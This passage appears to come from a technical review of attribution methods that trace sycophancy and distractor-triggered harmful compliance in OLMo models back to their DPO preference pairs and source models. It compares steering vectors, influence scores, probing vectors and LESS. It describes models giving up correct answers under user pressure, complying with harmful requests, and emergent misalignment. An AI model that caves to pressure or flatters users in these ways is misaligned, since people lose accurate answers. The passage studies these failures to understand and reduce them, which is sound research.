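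Dixon and colleagues also compared influence scores with projections, using the same contrasting completions to define both. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.317 across examples and 0.504 across layers. Curvature can't account for all of the difference between the rankings, because the projection also leaves out the loss gradient and the cross-input kernel. The toxicity results suggest that the extra information in influence scores is useful for steering, though the weights may also help just by concentrating on fewer examples. They leave comparisons with other ways of weighting the data to future work.

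Someone could apply the method to sycophancy by weighting the contrasting responses and projecting preference pairs onto the improved direction. But any agreement between those projections and influence scores would be partly built in, because influence scores would have helped define the direction.

### Why a direction can control sycophancy without identifying its source

A steering experiment measures only part of what attribution needs. Let $S$ be the model's sycophancy, $a$ the activation at the steering layer, and $\theta_{\text{up}}$ the parameters above that layer. If preference pair $i$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$, then

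$$\frac{dS}{d\epsilon} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{da}{d\epsilon} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_{\text{up}}}\cdot\frac{d\theta_{\text{up}}}{d\epsilon}$$

Steering tests $\partial S/\partial a$ by changing the activation and observing the behaviour. It doesn't measure $da/d\epsilon$, the preference pair's effect on the activation, which could be zero for every pair if, for example, pretraining had already fixed the activation. The last term covers changes in how the upper layers respond, which a direction at a lower layer can't capture.

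A direction can also work in a model that rarely shows the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues measured 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and sycophancy was among those that steering increased most. They classify it as steerable, meaning the unsteered model doesn't express it strongly but steering brings it out. A working sycophancy direction is therefore no evidence that preference training made the model sycophantic.

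Even if a direction controls a behaviour, training may produce that behaviour in another way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied a persona direction in models that became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Removing the direction from the activations reduced the misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradient during training had no effect. Training apparently produced the same behaviour through other changes to the parameters. The paper also cites an experiment in which steering away from the persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. This may be because training compensated for the steering, and the compensation remained after the steering stopped.

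Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiple-choice questions for steering and for fine-tuning. The steering vector derived from these questions raised Llama 2 7B Chat's sycophancy score on open-ended questions from 0.58 to 1.26, but fine-tuning the model on the sycophantic answers lowered the score to 0.00. They used supervised fine-tuning and hadn't tuned the training settings, but the result suggests that projection scores may not predict the effect of training. These examples define the direction, so they should project strongly onto it, yet training on them didn't make the model's open-ended answers more sycophantic.

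Successful steering doesn't single out one direction to project onto. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that a model's behaviour can't determine a unique vector. Suppose some direction $n$, perhaps one that reflects response length, has no effect on the upper layers. Then $v$ and $v+n$ steer the model identically, but projecting preference pairs onto $v+n$ would also reward length. The two vectors could rank the pairs quite differently, and no steering experiment could show which ranking was better.

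## Searching a real preference dataset for the source of sycophancy

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used activation directions to trace a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3, to real preference pairs. The model usually refuses harmful requests, but after DPO it gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri call this distractor-triggered compliance. The model almost never did it before DPO, and nobody had introduced it on purpose. The DPO dataset contained 378,341 preference pairs. To make them, the developers had sampled responses from 20 language models, asked GPT-4o to grade them, and paired the best response to each prompt with another chosen at random.

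### A behaviour with identifiable source pairs

Take a prompt $x$ to which the model responds with $y_0$ before DPO and $y_1$ after it. The behaviour-change vector and the vector for preference pair $i$ are

$$v_b = \bar a(x,y_1) - \bar a(x,y_0), \qquad v_i = \bar a(x_i,y_{c,i}) - \bar a(x_i,y_{r,i})$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation over a response at one layer. All four averages come from the model before DPO. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This is close to the projection score for a preference pair, but it also divides by the length of $v_i$, so a pair doesn't rank higher just because its two responses differ a lot.

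Xiao and Aranguri had first found the behaviour using the same vectors. They computed the similarity between several hundred ordinary user prompts and several hundred preference pairs, then grouped the prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group showed that DPO had taught the model to use more bold text, and another showed that the model gave longer replies to "Hello". A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, matched to pairs in which the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses.

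To trace this behaviour, they generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 for which the model gave a harmful response only after DPO and only with the added instruction. They averaged the 150 behaviour-change vectors into one, which they call the probing vector. Adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on prompts with an added instruction and had little effect on prompts without one.

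They compared the probing vector with two other ways of ranking the pairs. For the first, they adapted LESS to preference data by replacing the language-modelling loss with the DPO loss. They trained a LoRA on a random 5% of the pairs for four epochs and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. The target was 150 comparisons in which the harmful response was chosen. For the second, they had a language model rate the toxicity of both responses and scored each pair by subtracting the rejected response's rating from the chosen one's.

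Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, and retrained. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.6% without any change to the data:

| Ranking | Cost of ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS | $320 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
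| Toxicity judge | $500 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Probing vector | $30 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs closest to the probing vector, 8% of the data, cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping their labels cut it by 78%, though swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also cut it by about a third. Removing the pairs did not change scores on a maths benchmark, but swapping 30,000 labels lowered those scores by 3 to 4 points, whichever ranking was used.

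The source pairs were easy to recognise. In one, a user asks for a medieval British insult to "tobi"; the chosen response supplies it and the rejected response declines. A judge given only the text can find such pairs, and when 3,000 pairs were removed, the judge and LESS both outperformed the probing vector.

LESS did worse when Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs than when they removed 3,000. They suggest that gradient similarity becomes noisy further down the ranking, but swapping the labels of the same 30,000 pairs worked well, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The linear theory also predicts that swapping the labels of a well-fitted pair changes behaviour at least twice as much as removing it, but with 3,000 pairs, swapping had less effect than removal for all three methods. Some of these irregularities may be training noise, since the reported confidence intervals cover variation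 between test prompts but not between training runs.

The probing vector appears to need little compute partly because the count leaves out the search for the 150 prompts. That search involved sampling about 3.2 million responses and having a language model rate them for toxicity. LESS used the same prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them.

### Sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3

Blank and colleagues used the same method to look for the source of sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B, but it failed. The model gave up correct answers 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning, so nearly all the increase came from DPO.

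The DPO data have two main parts of about 125,000 pairs each. The first contains the pairs of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B responses described earlier, called delta-learning pairs because the model learns from the difference in quality. In the second, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from the responses of 23 open models. Another 10,000 pairs contain longer conversations. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave a sycophantic agreement rate of 38.1% (35% in the paper's text), and training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave 21.1%.

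In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. The student therefore became almost three times as sycophantic as the teacher whose responses it was trained to prefer. DPO can do this because it learns from the contrast between the two teachers. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\big(p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x)\big)$, and the earlier formula for the optimal policy becomes

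$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A response becomes more probable relative to the others if the ratio is higher for it, even if both teachers rarely give it.

Blank and colleagues therefore expected the log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates to predict the student's rate. They regenerated the delta-learning responses with different teachers from three model families and trained 15 new students. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). With the original teachers in reversed roles, the rate fell to 0.6%. Some of the rates are worth comparing directly. All students started at 12.5%:

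| Chosen teacher | Its rate | Rejected teacher | Its rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.4% | OLMo-2-32B | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1% | OLMo-2-7B | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | 6.6% |

The OLMo 2 results support the log-ratio explanation. The smaller model is more sycophantic, and students became more sycophantic when it wrote the chosen responses. The last two rows are evidence against the explanation. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its responses almost doubled the student's rate of sycophancy. Here the student seems to have learned something that comes with a larger teacher, regardless of how sycophantic the teacher is.

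The correlation also depends heavily on the students taught by Qwen3-0.6B. Refitting the published rates for only the ten students with other teachers lowers $R^2$ from 0.76 to about 0.18. Some drop is expected because those ten cover a much narrower range of log-ratios, but the evidence for a smooth relationship is weaker than the original fit suggests.

The near-zero rate of the student with reversed teachers may not reflect better judgement either. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of its responses contained no recognisable answer. When the user named a specific wrong option, it still gave in 82% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B similarly gives in to 0.6% of challenges that name no alternative and 59% of those that do. A small model may repeat its last answer unless the user supplies another. If so, the students might be learning how strongly to react to a user's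 feedback, and sycophantic agreement would be one result.

Six other training objectives that contrast good and bad responses raised the rate to between 32% and 44%. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised it to 21.3%, slightly less than half the increase from DPO. Imitating the chosen responses therefore accounts for some of the effect, and the contrast with rejected responses accounts for more. In Tülu 3, whose preference pairs come from a varied pool of models, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in those pairs with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

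### No visible reward for giving in

Only 4% of the OLMo 3 pairs contain more than one user turn, which a pair needs to show a model giving in to a challenge. Blank and colleagues searched these for user corrections and found only 11 pairs with factual ones. In all 11, the user asks the model to fix something it missed, and both responses fix it.

The data could still reward agreement more generally, as Shapira and colleagues' theory of reward bias would require. A language model tested this by scoring how strongly each response endorses the user's position, from 0 to 1, without knowing which response was chosen. Chosen responses averaged 0.010 lower than rejected ones, but this average is not very informative, because 87% of the prompts express no position and count as ties by construction. When the user was wrong, chosen responses averaged 0.371 lower. In 3,761 of these pairs, exactly one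 response endorsed the false claim. That response was chosen in about 400 pairs (10.6%) and rejected in about 3,360.

If the model had learned directly from these comparisons, it should have become less sycophantic. Relabelling is also unlikely to help much, because most of the comparisons that mention a user's false belief are already labelled correctly.

### Two searches that came up empty

Blank and colleagues built a behaviour-change vector from their MMLU challenges and removed up to 60,000 of the pairs most similar to it, but sycophantic agreement did not fall. They conclude that the signal is spread over so many pairs that no small subset accounts for much of it. By contrast, removing under 1% of the pairs halved distractor-triggered compliance in OLMo 2, so the source of that behaviour was fairly concentrated.

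A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the ranking may be wrong. Blank and colleagues computed the activations for the new answers with the model after DPO, whereas Xiao and Aranguri used the model before DPO throughout. When Xiao and Aranguri tested both versions, steering with the vectors computed from both models raised harmful responses to 19% instead of 29%, perhaps because those vectors include other changes that DPO made to the activations. But the vectors from the two versions were very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.89 and 0.96, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole failure.

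A more basic problem is that the method, like other projection scores, can miss pairs that cause a behaviour without resembling it. Blank and colleagues do not report running influence functions, LESS or Concept Influence on this behaviour, so it is unknown whether a gradient-based ranking would have found better candidates.

They did try a second method, logit-linear selection. It starts with a system prompt $s$ that brings out the behaviour, and measures how much this prompt raises the log-probability of each response:

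$$w_i = \frac{\Delta(x_i,y_{c,i}) - \Delta(x_i,y_{r,i})}{n_{c,i}+n_{r,i}}, \qquad \Delta(x,y) = \log\pi(y|x,s) - \log\pi(y|x)$$

where $n_{c,i}$ and $n_{r,i}$ are the lengths of the two responses. A pair scores highly if the system prompt favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Finding a suitable prompt took some care. Telling the model that it was "extremely sycophantic" raised the rate by less than a point, while telling it that it yields to social pressure raised it by 16 points.

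Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs were hardly more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs. The two groups were equally sycophantic with the original training settings and differed by under 3 points with the method's own settings. Removing the top 25,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. On Tulu 2.5, an older collection of preference data, the selected pairs did produce more sycophancy than random ones, so the method can work when some pairs contribute more to sycophancy than others.

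Blank and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs:

| Random pairs | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 12.5% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

About 75,000 random pairs are enough to match the official DPO model, which is why removing 60,000 had so little chance of working. At least 65,000 delta-learning pairs would remain, along with most or all of the GPT-judged ones, so even random removal should leave the rate near 30%.

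The subsets alone can't show that the source is diffuse. If 1,000 powerful pairs caused the whole increase, a random 75,000 of the 125,000 would contain about 600 of them and could produce much of the effect. The main evidence for a diffuse source is the two failed rankings and the lack of visible examples. A stronger test of the probing vector would train one student on the 25,000 pairs with the lowest scores and another on 25,000 random pairs. If the ranking is informative, the first student should be clearly less sycophantic.

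### How small effects add up

If each of the 125,000 delta-learning pairs raised the sycophancy rate by 0.0002 percentage points, together they would raise it by 25 points, roughly the observed increase. If the rate varies by 1 point between runs, then by the earlier formula for retraining noise, detecting the effect of one such pair would take 200 million training runs with it and 200 million without it.

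Now suppose an attribution method estimates each effect with a random error of 0.002 points, ten times the effect itself. Almost half of the pairs (46%) would get a negative score even though they all contribute to sycophancy. The pairs with the largest positive errors would rank highest, so removing the top 30,000 would lower the rate by 6 points, the same as removing 30,000 at random. If instead 500 pairs caused the 25 points, each would have an effect of 0.05 points, 25 times the error, and those pairs would rank highest.

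The same errors matter much less when the estimates are summed over many pairs. For a group of 10,000 pairs, the true effect is 2 points and the random errors add up to only about 0.2 points, because most of them cancel. A method that is too noisy to measure the influence of a single pair could therefore still measure the influence of a large group. Errors that all pairs share, such as a bias toward a certain response format, wouldn't cancel.

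Yang and colleagues measured a pattern like this in the same OLMo 3 dataset. In their sample of 1,553 pairs, the difference between chosen and rejected responses along their opinion-based direction averaged 0.020, with a median of zero. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 between pairs, more than five times the average. At that average, the differences over 260,000 pairs would add up to about 5,200. Random differences with the same standard deviation but an average of zero would typically add up to about 56 in either direction.

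Real effects aren't additive. In the random subsets, the first 50,000 pairs raised the rate by 14.8 points and the next 50,000 by only 5.7. Influence scores computed on the full dataset would reflect the smaller effect.

### Attribution to groups and source models

No single pair in the OLMo 3 data stands out as a source of sycophancy, but the behaviour can still be traced to how the pairs were generated. Using Qwen3-32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones clearly made the model more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues established this by retraining on the same prompts with responses from other models, which tests the effect of the whole group of pairs rather than any single one.

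Xiao and Aranguri used attribution scores to choose such groups. For each of the 20 models that wrote responses for OLMo 2, they calculated what share of its chosen responses belonged to the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. The share was 1.9% for InternLM-2.5-20B, compared with 0.8% on average. They then removed every pair involving any of the four most over-represented models and retrained. With the probing vector, harmful responses fell to 2.3%. The best result, 1.2%, came from a variant that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour-change vectors and keeps the highest similarity. This 85% cut was larger than any achieved by removing individually selected pairs, and the maths benchmark score didn't drop.

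The improvement required removing far more data, since the four models behind the best result wrote about a quarter of all chosen responses. Xiao and Aranguri didn't compare this with removing four randomly chosen models. Removing the four entirely different models selected with the toxicity judge lowered the rate to 3.0%. Filtering data by source model therefore seems useful, but the experiment doesn't identify particular models as the cause.

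For sycophancy, the GPT-judged half of the OLMo 3 data would be a good place to try this. Researchers could group the pairs by which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses, add up the influence scores in each group, and then check the totals by retraining without the responses of one model at a time. With 23 models, that takes 23 training runs instead of 125,000, although it would be better to repeat each run with several seeds.

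Source models differ in many ways, so even a correct group attribution does not identify the mechanism. Qwen3-32B is more sycophantic than Qwen3-0.6B, but it is also more accurate and writes better. To separate these properties, researchers could train one teacher not to give in under pressure, check that its other abilities are unchanged, and use it to regenerate the chosen responses. If the student still became as sycophantic as before, the teacher's sycophancy would not be the cause.

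Blank and colleagues recommend that developers take chosen and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates, for instance by having a judge select from a large pool. The Tülu 3 result supports this, but the GPT-judged half of the OLMo 3 data still raised the sycophancy rate by almost 9 points.

### How much of sycophancy doubled

The doubled rate comes from a single test, by Blank and colleagues. On the same two OLMo 3 checkpoints, scores on the three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used rose by only 2 to 4 points during DPO. Those scores were already high, but that doesn't account for the difference, because the odds of a sycophantic response became 3.2 times as high in the test by Blank and colleagues and only 1.2 to 1.4 times as high on the benchmarks.

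The wording of the challenges probably matters more. In Blank and colleagues' 11 challenges, the user says that an answer is wrong, or might be, without proposing another. SycEval, the closest of the three benchmarks, uses rebuttals that argue for an invented wrong answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that name a wrong option, and the rate didn't rise with these (97.5% before DPO and 96.7% after). DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon an answer when the user offered no alternative. It had little room to make the model more likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, because the model almost always did so already in this test.

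Even among the 11 challenges, the rates ranged from 0% to 65% before DPO and from 0% to 92% after it. The questions were also unusually easy, since the study used only those that all 49 models answered correctly. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not defend an answer or ask what was wrong with it. Still, both studies found that the rate under pressure rose during DPO in OLMo 3 and fell in Tülu 3.

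The findings may also not hold for human preferences. Models wrote both responses in each OLMo 3 pair, and either GPT-4.1 or a rule based on model size determined the label. Human annotators make different mistakes, and the source of sycophancy in a dataset like HH-RLHF could be more concentrated. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from the OLMo and Tülu families.

Average rates can hide changes that matter for attribution. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then measured how much more often the model abandoned it under pressure than after a neutral remark. Post-training as a whole reduced this difference for OLMo 3 7B Instruct. They didn't distinguish between abandoning right and wrong verdicts, so the result doesn't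 contradict the rise that Blank and colleagues found during DPO.

Huang and Cai also asked which earlier checkpoint best predicts the questions on which the finished model gives in to pressure. After accounting for the model's behaviour without pressure, predictions based on the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining error, and those based on the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. Preference training can change which questions a model gives in on even if it hardly changes how often the model gives in on average. A target quantity averaged over all questions would miss such a change, but separate targets for groups of questions could detect it.
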